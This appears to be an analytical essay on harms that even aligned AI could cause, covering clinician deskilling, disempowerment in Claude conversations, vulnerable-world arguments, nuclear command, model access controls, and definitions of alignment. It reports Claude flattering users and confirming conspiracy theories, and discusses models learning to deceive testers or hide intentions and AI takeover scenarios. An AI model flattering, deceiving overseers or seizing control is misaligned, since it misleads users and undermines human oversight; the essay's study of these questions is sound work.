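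Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. After it was introduced, they found at least one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it. The 95% confidence interval for this 6-percentage-point drop is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Something other than lost skill could still explain the result. The study compares two periods, and the patients or the working conditions may have changed between them. The doctors seem to have been busier in the later period, when they did 1,382 examinations, including 734 with AI, up from 795 in the earlier one. A doctor in a hurry may miss more. A study that randomly chose which doctors got the AI, and later tested all of them without it, would rule out these other explanations.

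There is also strong evidence that the AI helps while it is on. Saeed Soleymanjahi and colleagues pooled 44 randomised trials in 2024 and found that doctors detected adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and in 36.7% without it. But if working with AI does weaken doctors' skills, some of these trials may overstate the benefit. Where the same doctors examined patients both with and without the AI, using it might have worsened their results without it.

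The Polish doctors found adenomas in about 25% of patients when they had the AI on. That was slightly better than with it off, though the difference was small enough to be chance, and it was still below the 28.4% from before the AI was introduced. The comparison between periods has the same weaknesses as before, but it suggests that having the AI on may not be enough to keep patients safe.

Losing a skill may be harmless if people no longer need it. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. Doctors, however, need to be able to spot growths themselves, at least for now, because many clinics don't have the AI and existing systems still miss some growths.

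The loss can also go unnoticed. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that plausible AI output makes an organisation look as capable as before while its people lose their skills. Rohde has no new data, but cites a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI while believing it had made them faster. AI has since improved so much at programming that the 19% is out of date, but people may be no better at judging how much it helps them.

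If the loss of skill is real, it came from using the system, and the patients harmed were those examined without AI. The system had no hidden aim and marked suspicious spots as the doctors wanted, so making it follow their instructions more closely would not have helped. The doctors presumably also wanted to keep their skills, but the system's job was to find growths.

### Disempowerment in ordinary conversations

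The largest study of harm from use, *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude, using software that let the researchers study patterns without reading raw transcripts. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, and studying private conversations on this scale probably requires someone inside the company.

The study counts people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A single transcript rarely shows whether any of this happened, so the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation had the *potential* to cause it.

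Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, the potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. But if a billion people each had one conversation a week, one in a thousand would be a million conversations a week.

Claude sometimes confirmed users' elaborate stories of persecution, or told them that a partner was "toxic" or "narcissistic". Some people asked it what to say in their romantic lives over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and it wrote complete messages for them to send and advised them how many hours to wait before replying. In a few cases, this seems to have caused real harm. Some users acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed, and others regretted messages it had written for them. One said "it wasn't me".

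The study doesn't show how these people would have fared without AI. A friend might also have called the partner toxic, and a website might have confirmed the conspiracy theory. Conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common in users' feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers don't know why. The kind of user who leaves feedback may have changed, or people may have come to trust AI more.

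This is the one case where better intent alignment might have prevented some of the harm. Users gave more thumbs-up ratings than usual to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Developers often train models on human ratings, and a model that learns to seek approval may flatter someone who wanted an honest opinion. That model isn't trying to do what its user wants, in Christiano's sense, so perfect intent alignment would remove this kind of flattery.

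Intent alignment wouldn't remove all of the harm, because some users want to be flattered. If a man asks an AI for a message to send to his girlfriend and sends it, he has received what he asked for. He may regret it a month later, but an AI that refused because it thought he should find his own words would be putting its judgement above his. A well-aligned AI might ask whether he would rather write the message himself, and would write it if he said no.

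### An experiment that could separate the stages

None of these studies compares possession, availability and use in the same setting. That comparison would require researchers to control who had a capability, who knew about it and whether anyone had used it.

They could do this on a small scale by hiring people online to work in teams under managers who sometimes underpay them. Team members can write to each other privately and decide whether to complain. The capability is an AI that reads their messages and tells the manager who is organising the complaint. The researchers would assign teams at random to five conditions:

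1. There is no such AI.
2. The manager has it but can't switch it on without the workers seeing, and the workers know this.
3. The manager has it on the same terms, but the workers don't know that it exists.
4. No manager has it yet, but the workers know that any manager can buy it from the next day.
5. The manager has it running, and the workers know.

If workers complained less in the second condition than in the first, possession of the AI would have caused harm before anyone used it. A similar drop in complaints in the fourth condition would show an effect of availability, and any further drop in the fifth would come from use. The third condition would show whether the AI has any effect when only the manager knows about it. It might, since a manager who could identify the organisers at any time might feel freer to underpay people.

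The researchers would need roughly 1,600 workers in each condition, or 8,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in complaints from 50% to 45%. They would need more in practice, because members of the same team influence each other. The AI would also have to obey the manager perfectly in every condition where he had it, so that misalignment could not explain the results.

People risking a few dollars may not behave like citizens who fear the police, and we couldn't learn much about wars from an experiment of this kind. It also couldn't settle the dispute about harm that has no effects. If the workers and managers in the third condition behaved exactly like those in the first, a republican could still say that the workers were in their manager's power, and counting complaints wouldn't show whether that had made them worse off.

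## Can laws and design remove the harm and keep the capability?

The workplace experiment would vary the capability and leave the rules around it alone. An experiment that instead kept the capability fixed and changed the laws, owners and safeguards around it would help decide between the views in the earlier sections. If a harm remains under every arrangement that people could realistically set up and maintain, it is inherent in practice, and people can avoid it only by doing without the capability. If it disappears under even one such arrangement, the capability alone was not enough to cause it.

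Some harms from AI clearly depend on the rules and practices around it. A law school that moves its exams back into the classroom can trust its marks again, although its students still have the same AI. One change that removes a harm is enough to show that the harm isn't inherent. It is harder to show that a harm is inherent, because even after many changes have failed, somebody may think of one that works.

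Much also depends on what "realistically" means. A country could share the proceeds of AI among everyone who lost a job, but this isn't a realistic option if it would leave the country unable to defend itself against a neighbour that spent its own proceeds on weapons. People who call a harm inherent and people who blame society for it often agree about what AI does but disagree about which arrangements are realistic.

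### Dafoe on competition

Allan Dafoe, who helped introduce the idea of structural risk, argued in 2015 that competition between societies leaves them few arrangements to choose from. He was answering scholars who say that a technology opens a door but forces nobody through it. Dafoe, who now works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that he agrees technology opens the door, but that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

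A group can ignore a powerful new tool until another group adopts it and becomes richer or better armed. The rest then have to adopt it too or gradually lose resources to that group. Eventually nearly every surviving society uses the tool, even if most wish nobody had invented it. This can happen without war, since a government that sees the danger can copy its rival in advance.

Dafoe's main example is Japan. Its Tokugawa rulers, who governed a society with the samurai at the top, brought the country's gunmakers under central control and paid them not to make guns. Historians dispute how completely Japan gave up guns, but its weapons certainly fell far behind Europe's. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships, demonstrated their cannons, and promised to return with more. The Tokugawa government fell within 15 years, and its successors began learning Western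 industry as fast as they could.

Japan followed a different path from other states for about two centuries, largely because the sea protected it. Dafoe looked for an unusually clear case, so Japan's example can't show how often competition removes a choice. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that competitive pressure is general, and that leaders do more to speed up new technology when competition between states makes them fear attack or coercion. By contrast, *No True Scotland* collects examples of premodern societies whose technology developed in surprising directions, and suggests that more paths were viable than people usually assume.

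Even if Dafoe is right, competition only pushes countries away from choices that put them at a disadvantage. It might force a country to use AI in its army and factories, but not to leave its former clerks penniless, unless supporting them cost so much that the country fell behind. So Dafoe's mechanism gives more reason to expect that countries will have powerful AI than to expect any particular harm at home.

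### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Competition matters less if a single person can do the damage. In *The vulnerable world hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls (beneficial technologies) and grey ones (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that almost certainly devastates civilisation by default. By devastation, Bostrom means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population.

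Bostrom's "by default" refers to a world like the present one, where states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law and no institution can reliably solve global problems. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom hypothesises that if these conditions persist and technology keeps advancing, somebody will eventually draw a black ball. He thinks the hypothesis should be taken seriously but doesn't argue that it is true.

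His best-known example is a world where anyone could make an atom bomb from household materials. An AI that helped its user design a deadly virus might pose a similar danger, which would then depend on how many people have such an AI. Suppose each of these people independently has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting a catastrophic attack in a given year.

| People with the capability | Yearly chance of a successful attack, no defences | If defences stop 99% of attempts |
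|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% |
| 100 million | Almost 100% | 63% |

With very good defences, a hundred times as many people can have the capability at the same risk, but giving it to everyone would still be unsafe. A new vaccine or detector could also make an existing technology less dangerous, so the urn metaphor can mislead by suggesting that each ball's colour is fixed.

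Bostrom also describes black balls that can cause catastrophe even if nobody wants one. One is a weapon that favors striking first so strongly that each side attacks out of fear, as in the example of North and South. Another is a profitable activity that does a little damage each time but ruins everyone if enough people do it.

Bostrom thinks people could escape a vulnerable world through much stronger policing and world government, so such a world doesn't make the harm inherent. As an example of such policing, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that an AI monitors for signs of an attack. He presents this as something humanity might need in an extreme case, not as a proposal for today. The tags could well prevent an attack, but everyone would then live constantly under the power that the citizens feared from the message reader.

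### Nine ways to command a nuclear weapon

Nuclear weapons come closest to a real variation test, because nine states have them and each has its own system for controlling them. An American president can order a launch without anyone else's consent, and most American weapons have coded locks. A British submarine crew can fire without a code from London, and carries a sealed letter from the prime minister to open if the government has been destroyed. China long kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime. Generals have much more say over the weapons in Pakistan than in India.

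Control of nuclear weapons has changed within countries too. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower gave some American commanders authority to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they couldn't reach him. Later governments relied more on locks and central orders. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls the difficulty an "always/never" dilemma, because the weapons must always work when the right person gives the order and never work otherwise. Measures that help meet one requirement usually make the other harder to meet.

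Under all these arrangements, a small group controls the weapons in secret behind armed guards. This supports Winner's claim that the bomb needs a strict chain of command. The sample is small, though, with only nine states that copied from each other. None has tried requiring a parliament's approval before every use, but even a state that did would need guards to keep everyone else away from the weapons.

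The effect of nuclear weapons on the rest of society varies. Britain and France have had them for decades and are still democracies, so a country can have a chain of command for the bomb without organizing all of society that way. These arrangements make less difference to people in a targeted city, because a government can still kill them deliberately even if better locks on the weapons make accidental deaths less likely.

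South Africa removed this power by dismantling the six bombs it had built. Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in the 1990s, though it never had full control of them, and Russia later invaded. Ukraine's experience gives other governments a reason to hesitate before disarming, which is how Dafoe's mechanism would work in practice.

### Restricted and open models in 2026

Companies have begun to put layers of control around their strongest AI. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safeguards at every stage. Researchers contain new models in isolated computing environments, staff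 closely monitor their use inside the company, and protections against misuse apply after release.

Anthropic's arrangement is closer to the variation test. According to its November 2026 announcement, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Comparing the damage people do with each would vary the rules while keeping capability almost fixed. The comparison would be imperfect because a hospital's security team and the general public would behave differently even with identical software.

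Companies mostly choose these restrictions themselves. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but note that most such efforts remain voluntary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were giving some models to selected partners first and that OpenAI was pausing some work, but that neither company was stopping.

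They also control only their own models. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the best closed ones. Someone who has downloaded a model can retrain it to remove its safeguards, and its developer can't take it back. An open-weight model will therefore often follow an attacker's instructions when a closed one would refuse.

Cost used to be another barrier. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an attack that needs $1 million of computing today would need about $77,000 in a year and less than $500 in three years. Dangerous tasks might not get cheaper as fast as benchmark tasks have, and costs will also fall for defenders.

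Restricting a model delays the spread of its capabilities by months, and the value of that delay depends on what people do with the time. A browser maker with early access could find and fix its browser's flaws in weeks. A hospital that depends on a 15-year-old scanner might not be able to fix it at all, and would then be no safer when an open-weight model with the same capabilities arrived.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes this kind of problem as a gap between what AI can do and people's ability to monitor and restrain it. The gap can widen without causing a disaster if the safeguards had plenty of margin to begin with. There is no agreed way to measure either AI's capabilities or people's ability to restrain them, so it is hard to tell how much margin is left.

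### Concentrating the capability or letting it spread

Suppose an AI could help one person kill millions. If everyone can use it, the world is vulnerable in Bostrom's sense. If only a few companies or governments can use it, fewer people can attack, but those few have power over everyone else.

Some people hope that a friendly country will build superintelligence first. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first to build it could easily neutralise everyone else's defences. Some who hold this view want a US-led coalition of democracies to win the race and then press other countries into a deal that stops the technology from spreading. Amadori and colleagues point out that the winner might not stay internally stable. The winning country's citizens would also have to worry about a coup by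 whoever ran the AI, with no foreign rival strong enough to oppose it.

This creates a problem for the variation test. Concentrating the AI prevents attacks by lone individuals, and spreading it prevents rule by a few. Each harm disappears under some arrangement, so neither is inherent on its own. But there may be no arrangement that removes both. People would then face one harm or the other for as long as the capability existed, which is bad enough to count as inherent in practice.

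Whether the choice is this stark depends on the capability. Most of what AI does, such as translation or bookkeeping, can spread freely without letting anyone kill millions. With its two versions of one model, Anthropic is trying to spread the ordinary abilities and hold back the dangerous ones. This seems sensible in biology, where few people outside laboratories need help with dangerous viruses. It works less well in cybersecurity, because a company looking for flaws in its own software needs the same skill as someone trying to break in.

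Several holders could also watch each other, under courts and inspectors that none of them controlled. That would reduce the power of any one holder, but it would need the kind of cooperation between rivals that Bostrom says the world lacks.

### The argument that no design could be safe

A small group of writers thinks the whole search for better arrangements is hopeless. Their theory, "substrate needs convergence", is about AI that can maintain and reproduce itself without people. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* sets it out in nine steps, which come to roughly this:

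1. No system can fully sense, model or control its surroundings.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself has effects that even a superintelligence can't foresee.
3. Because of these effects, some of its parts will act to expand themselves more than it intended.
4. Natural selection favours those parts.
5. Holding them back takes more control than any system can have.
6. Parts that serve their own needs most efficiently gradually replace the others.
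7. Silicon machines and living things have incompatible physical needs.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. A superintelligence will therefore eventually destroy all biological life, whatever values it started with.

The opening steps of the argument are reasonable, but they prove less than they seem to. *The convergent dynamic we missed* says that no control method can constrain *most* of an AI's effects on its environment. But a safe AI may only have to control the effects that could kill people, just as a thermostat keeps a room warm without controlling where the air goes.

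Steps 3 and 4 depend on an analogy with cancer, in which cells that multiply out of turn sometimes escape the immune system. Selection works only on things that copy themselves and pass on their differences. A computer can check a copied file against a 256-bit digital fingerprint, and a randomly damaged copy would pass about once in 10⁷⁷ attempts. Supporters of the theory accept that this works for files but worry about a machine economy that keeps learning new code and redesigning its own hardware, which would have no fixed original to check against. Some unwanted variation seems likely in a system like that.

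Step 5 is the weakest step, and people on both sides call it the crux. Suppose 100 self-serving variants appear each year, existing ones double in number, and an annual inspection then removes 90% of the total. The number just before each inspection levels off at 125. If the inspection removed only 40%, the number would grow by more than 20% a year without limit. The inspection has to remove more than half, and the first four steps don't show that it can't.

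The best defence of step 5 is that selection also favours the variants that inspectors miss, much as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria behind. The share of variants that inspectors catch could then fall from 90% towards 40%. *Lenses of Control* argues that evolution works on every part of a system all the time, and so finds every flaw in the system's defences. This is a good reason to think that inspectors would have to keep improving, but not that they must fail, since a superintelligence could improve its inspections too and could forbid its parts to copy themselves without permission. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* leaves the proof of step 5 to others and aims only to show that the theory is plausible.

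Step 6 depends on step 5. Step 7 is true inside a chip factory, which uses heat and chemicals that would kill a person, but people live a short drive from such factories. Step 8 may be right about a machine economy that no longer needed people, though the argument gives it little support.

One might also object that the theory would prove humanity doomed even without AI, because people too cause side effects they can't foresee and reward growth. *Lenses of Control* answers that people depend on the living world and so have a constant reason to look after it, whereas machines don't. But an aligned AI would also have a reason, because its operator wants to live. The answer therefore works only if the AI's aim erodes over time, which is the claim in step 5.

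Even if all nine steps were right, they would show only that alignment fails to last, because by the end the AI is no longer trying to do what its operator wants. *Substrate Needs Convergence* limits the theory to AI comprehensive enough to form a fully self-sufficient machine ecosystem, so people could avoid the problem by keeping the power stations and chip factories under human control. Competition might make that difficult, but that would be Dafoe's argument rather than a limit on what any design can do.

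### Could an aligned AI repair the harm itself?

Optimists about aligned AI might argue instead that it could undo whatever harm its existence causes. On this view, an AI clever enough to upset the job market should also be clever enough to advise on how to fix it. *Lenses of Control* rejects a version of this idea, in which the AI would notice unwanted side effects, act more cautiously and counteract its earlier mistakes until things settled into a stable state.

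In the discussion of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, one reader argues that if people can work out that an AI will eventually become dangerous, an aligned AI could work it out too. It might then shut itself down, like a villager who learns that a werewolf's bite will make him kill his neighbours. Another participant replies that the AI might also care about other things and keep running for their sake.

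Unlike the villager, an intent-aligned AI aims at what its operator wants. It would presumably warn him, and it would shut down if he agreed, but it would keep running if he wanted it to. The same is true of smaller repairs, so whether an aligned AI fixes a harm depends on whether its operator asks it to.

Operators will often ask their AI to repair a harm when it falls on them. Anthropic and OpenAI have a strong reason to use AI to replace the encryption they found to be weak, because their own systems depend on it. But a dictator with a list of dissidents doesn't want the harm repaired, and the dissidents can't give his AI instructions.

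The two firms that each gain by replacing their workers are an intermediate case. Firm A's AI would be giving it bad advice if it told A to keep its workers whatever firm B did. But both firms make more profit when both keep their workers than when both replace them, so their AIs could help them negotiate a deal and check that neither broke it. This might work with two firms, but it would be much harder with a hundred.

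Some harm can't be repaired. For example, no AI can take back a medical record that somebody has already copied. Some repairs might also make people more dependent on AI. If doctors become worse at spotting growths, a better AI could find the growths for them, but they would then need it even more.

The operator's power is the hardest problem to fix. A government could ask its AI to design a lock that prevents the system from reading anyone's messages without a court's approval, even if the government orders it to. But a government has less reason to accept this limit than a drinker has to give a friend the key to the alcohol cabinet, because other people suffer when the government abuses its power.

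Changing who can direct an AI would help more. An independent ombudsman could have an AI as good as the government's and a legal right to inspect how the government used its own. People harmed by an AI they didn't operate could then get help from one that worked for them. But somebody would first have to pass a law allowing this, and an AI aligned with the government would help draft it only if the government wanted it.

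### The case for not building it

If people can't rely on institutions or AI to remove the harm, they could decide not to create the capability. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, published the statement in October 2025, and its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

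Perfect intent alignment would largely meet the condition about control, at least for whoever was in control. The condition about public support matters more to everyone else. Meeting it would only partly answer Sparrow's complaint. The builders would no longer be choosing a master for people they hadn't asked, but people who agreed once might be unable to change their minds later.

The best argument for a ban is that it avoids the choice between concentrating the capability and letting it spread. A capability is also easier to stop before anyone has it. Training the strongest models still takes enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, and inspecting them would intrude on people's lives far less than a freedom tag.

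Competition is the most serious objection. A country that stopped would have to trust its rivals to stop as well, and companies have the same problem. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company wants developers to agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human abilities, partly because a lab that holds back alone can fall behind. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that this hurt its competitive position. A company can therefore stop by itself, though perhaps not for long.

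A ban would also delay the benefits. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so if superintelligence could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to about a million more deaths. Supporters of a ban can reply that existing AI already helps with medical research, and that a delay is much easier to recover from than a permanent dictatorship. This is a good reply if the danger is serious, but it leaves open how long people should be willing to wait.

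It is also unclear exactly what a ban would forbid. AI already does better than most experts at some kinds of mathematics and programming, but worse than a child at some physical tasks. OpenAI's proposal leaves the exact threshold open. A threshold set too low would stop useful work, and one set too high might take effect too late. Even a well-chosen threshold would leave people with the AI they have now, including models that can find flaws in well-protected systems.

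Enforcement would probably get harder with time. If better methods let developers train the same model with less computing power, inspectors would have to watch smaller data centres as well as the largest ones, and eventually perhaps ordinary offices. A ban that began by limiting a few companies could then require some of the surveillance that made a vulnerable world unattractive. While inspection is still easy, the ban's supporters would do well to improve defences against the AI that somebody may build anyway.

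## How broadly should alignment be defined?

A perfectly obedient superintelligence might or might not meet the safety condition in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, depending on whether "safely" covers only the chance that the AI acts against its operator or also what the operator could do with it. The word "aligned" is similarly ambiguous, and how we define it partly determines whether an aligned AI can be harmful at all.

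An aligned AI could be harmful if "aligned" means "tries to do what its operator wants", but not if it means "has good outcomes for everyone". Two people who agree on all the facts could therefore give opposite answers. Suppose a dictator's AI draws up a list of dissidents. One person calls this harm by an aligned AI, and the other says the AI is misaligned with the country's people, but they agree about the danger to the dissidents.

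The choice still has consequences, since it affects what researchers work on and what a company can claim when it calls its product aligned.

### How the word came to have two meanings

When Christiano defined alignment in 2018, he said that a broader definition would also be defensible, but he liked it less because he thought the additional problems it would include were much less urgent and expected them to need totally different techniques. For example, people who train and monitor models work on stopping an AI from deceiving its operator, while deciding how a country should share the proceeds of automation is a job for economists and legislators.

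The researcher Wei Dai replied that the word already had a broader meaning. Dai pointed to a 2015 page by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which did much of the early work on the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky described alignment as the study of how to develop advanced AIs "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". Christiano's definition also leaves out two problems that Dai considered urgent: helping people understand their own values, and protecting those values from manipulation by AI. Dai felt that using the word in Christiano's sense meant implicitly agreeing that these problems weren't urgent.

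Christiano answered that earlier usage had been mixed. A 2014 MIRI paper, for instance, called an AI aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals", which is about the AI's aims. He also thought Yudkowsky's definition was far too broad. An AI that predicts the world better will probably produce better outcomes, so anyone who improved an AI's predictions could claim to be working on alignment. But he took back his remark about urgency because he thought it was bad to use a definition to set research priorities.

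He was right to take it back. A problem's urgency can change within a few years, and urgent problems don't need to share a name. His point about techniques is a better reason for a narrow term, because it helps a laboratory or a funder decide whom to hire.

After this dispute, Christiano began using "intent alignment" for his own meaning of alignment. *"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* proposes "aimability" for making AI do what its developer, owner or user intends, whether or not that is good, and "goalcraft" for choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes. The distinction is clear, but "goalcraft" makes choosing goals for everyone sound like a technical skill, when much of the difficulty is in settling who has the right to choose.

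### Whose goals count

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two kinds of alignment by whose goals the AI serves. An AI has *direct alignment* if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of how this affects other people, and *social alignment* if it pursues goals consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

In one of their examples, Mark builds a system that recommends posts to keep people on a social network. It succeeds, but it also makes politics much more polarised. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he finds out and carries on regardless, the same software with the same effects is instead a failure of social alignment.

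Direct alignment is close to intent alignment but stricter about results. Korinek and Balwit also describe Ted, who wants an unbiased program for screening CVs and removes race from the training data. The program learns to use names, addresses and schools instead, and its decisions are still biased. They count this as a failure of direct alignment. An AI that made the same mistake while trying to be fair would still be aligned under Christiano's definition.

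The difference between direct and social alignment comes from *externalities*, which are effects on people who haven't agreed to them and aren't compensated for them. Some are good, such as the benefit to everyone else when an AI helps one laboratory make a discovery. A socially aligned AI may still cause some bad externalities, but it must weigh them as society would. In a made-up example that shows how hard this is, an owner could replace a clerk with an AI that would also lower prices for a customer. The table gives each person's income, or its equivalent in lower prices, in thousands of dollars a year.

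| | Owner | Clerk | Customer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | 30 | 40 | 120 |
| AI, no compensation | 80 | 10 | 50 | 140 |
| AI, owner pays the clerk 25 | 55 | 35 | 50 | 140 |

An AI that maximized only the owner's income would choose the second row. Economists model society's choice with a social welfare function, a rule that gives each outcome a score. If the rule adds up everyone's income, using the AI scores higher than not using it, with or without compensation. If the rule counts only the worst-off person's income, a standard named after the philosopher John Rawls, using the AI without compensation scores lowest of the three outcomes because it leaves the clerk with 10.

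Voting doesn't always settle such disagreements. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet noticed that majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose one person ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. In 1950 Kenneth Arrow showed that with three or more options, any method of combining people's rankings that meets a few reasonable conditions will sometimes fail to give a consistent result, unless one person dictates every choice.

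Korinek and Balwit therefore propose a weaker requirement: an AI is socially aligned if it never contradicts the rankings that people in society generally agree on. These rankings may cover only some of the choices the AI faces. In the example, all three people prefer the third row to the first. They don't agree on any other comparison, because the clerk objects to losing her job without compensation and the owner objects to paying compensation.

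This means an AI that replaced the clerk and paid her nothing would not contradict anything all three agree on. If the standard is unanimity, the owner can veto any rule that would cost him money. Korinek and Balwit suggest that near-universal agreement might be enough. That would protect 99 clerks from one owner, but it would also let 99 owners and customers overrule one clerk. Korinek and Balwit see rights as a common way for a society to record what it has agreed on. A right could protect the clerk, but she would need to have it before the AI arrived.

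Social alignment is therefore clearest where almost everyone already agrees, as they would about a coup. It helps less with automation, where people disagree about who should bear the losses. Korinek and Balwit recognise that much of social alignment would have to come from laws, markets and social norms. They also warn against leaving it to a well-meaning operator, who would become a dictator as soon as he misjudged society's wishes if no democratic process could correct him.

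### Aligning institutions as well as AI

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) argues that changing what the AI aims at isn't enough. Suppose someone joins a social network to make friends. The recommendation system measures this as engagement, the company reports it as daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Each level can serve the next faithfully while her original goal gets lost, and a recommendation system perfectly aligned with the company would only speed up that loss.

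Edelman and colleagues propose *full-stack alignment*, which means simultaneously aligning AI systems and institutions with what people value. They chose this more precise goal because "sociotechnical alignment", an existing name for broad approaches, could become an umbrella term that gives developers and policymakers little guidance.

To make their goal precise, they want AI systems and institutions to use "thick" models of value. Suppose the woman spends three hours scrolling. A model of her preferences would record that she prefers scrolling to anything else she could have done. A written instruction to "support connection" would leave the AI to guess what "connection" means. A thick model would record what she thinks friendship involves and why it matters to her, so the AI could tell a friendship from a habit she would like to break.

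This would help with cases like hers, where an institution has misunderstood what somebody wants. But Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. They say such a model would restrict what can count as a value without favouring any particular values. This is hard, because someone would have to decide whether, say, devotion to a celebrity is a value or a fad. A perfect understanding of people's values also wouldn't settle conflicts between people. The owner and the clerk may both understand exactly what the other cares about and still disagree.

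A project smaller than aligning a whole society might achieve more in the short run. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026) describes how the idea of alignment has expanded from human intentions to the social consequences of design choices. It calls for analysts to examine the decisions companies make, such as whom they hire to rate a model's answers and what they do when raters disagree. An outside auditor could check decisions like these, but it is unclear what anyone would inspect to find out whether a whole society was aligned.

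### Can one word cover competing goals?

A broad definition might seem to include everything in the narrow ones, so that progress on any part would count as progress on the whole. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, argue against this. They find three ideals behind the word:

- *Task Reliability*: the AI does what people want it to do, as competently as possible.
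- *Social Judiciousness*: the AI, in the setting where people use it, doesn't create or worsen undesirable social trends.
- *Takeover Avoidance*: the AI doesn't optimise for undesirable effects in the real world, such as taking control from humans.

Intent alignment doesn't match any of these exactly. An honest but clumsy AI could be intent-aligned and still fail at Task Reliability, and Mark's recommendation system could succeed at Task Reliability while making politics worse.

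Jha and colleagues argue that the ideals can conflict in practice. Researchers who worry about misinformation want models to make fewer false statements, but those who worry about an AI takeover may hesitate, because a model that knows more about the world and its own situation might also be better at deceiving its testers. Training a model so that its written reasoning never looks objectionable may please users, but it could also teach the model to hide its intentions.

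Both examples assume the AI might have aims of its own. A perfectly intent-aligned AI would not use better information to scheme against its operator. But the conflict between Task Reliability and Social Judiciousness would remain, because a recommendation system that does its job better keeps people scrolling longer.

Jha and colleagues conclude that no single ideal can unify the three because a measure that advances one may set back another, but this doesn't follow. Aspirin lowers the risk of blood clots and raises the risk of bleeding, yet doctors can still aim at their patients' health by weighing one risk against the other. A broad definition of alignment could work the same way. The conflicts do show that a single verdict of "more aligned" can leave out a loss, just as "healthier" would if it ignored the bleeding.

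They also consider the objection that the ideals rarely conflict. They accept that some measures, such as removing dangerous material from training data, help with more than one ideal, but say they have found no good published argument that this is the usual case. They also have no measurements of how often the ideals conflict. They suggest that researchers test, for instance, how much reducing false statements improves the abilities a model would need for scheming.

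### Keeping "alignment" narrow and calling the whole "safety"

Another option is to use "alignment" only for what the AI is trying to do, and "safety" for the wider aim of preventing harm. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI. On this definition, work on privacy or job losses is safety research as much as work on human extinction is. They say many people in the field would accept this in principle but act as if safety meant only future catastrophes, or only what engineers can do.

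The best argument from supporters of a broad definition is that small and large harms often have the same causes. A language model can produce hate speech and bomb instructions because its training data contained both. Someone who studies only one may miss something useful about the other.

They also argue that a field will reduce harm most effectively if it judges every project by how much harm it would prevent. This would be almost true by definition if people could judge that accurately. In practice they often can't, and a narrower field may do better because its members understand each other's work and can spot mistakes. Still, people can specialise within a broadly defined field, as hospital departments do within health.

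Google DeepMind's plan fits this use of the words fairly well, because misalignment is only one of its four kinds of risk. Shah and colleagues group the risks by what causes them, since that affects what might help. In misuse, the user is the adversary, and a company can restrict access. In misalignment, the AI is the adversary, and better training or monitoring might help. Mistakes happen because the world is complicated, and ordinary safety engineering can make them rarer. Structural risks come from factors such as incentives and culture.

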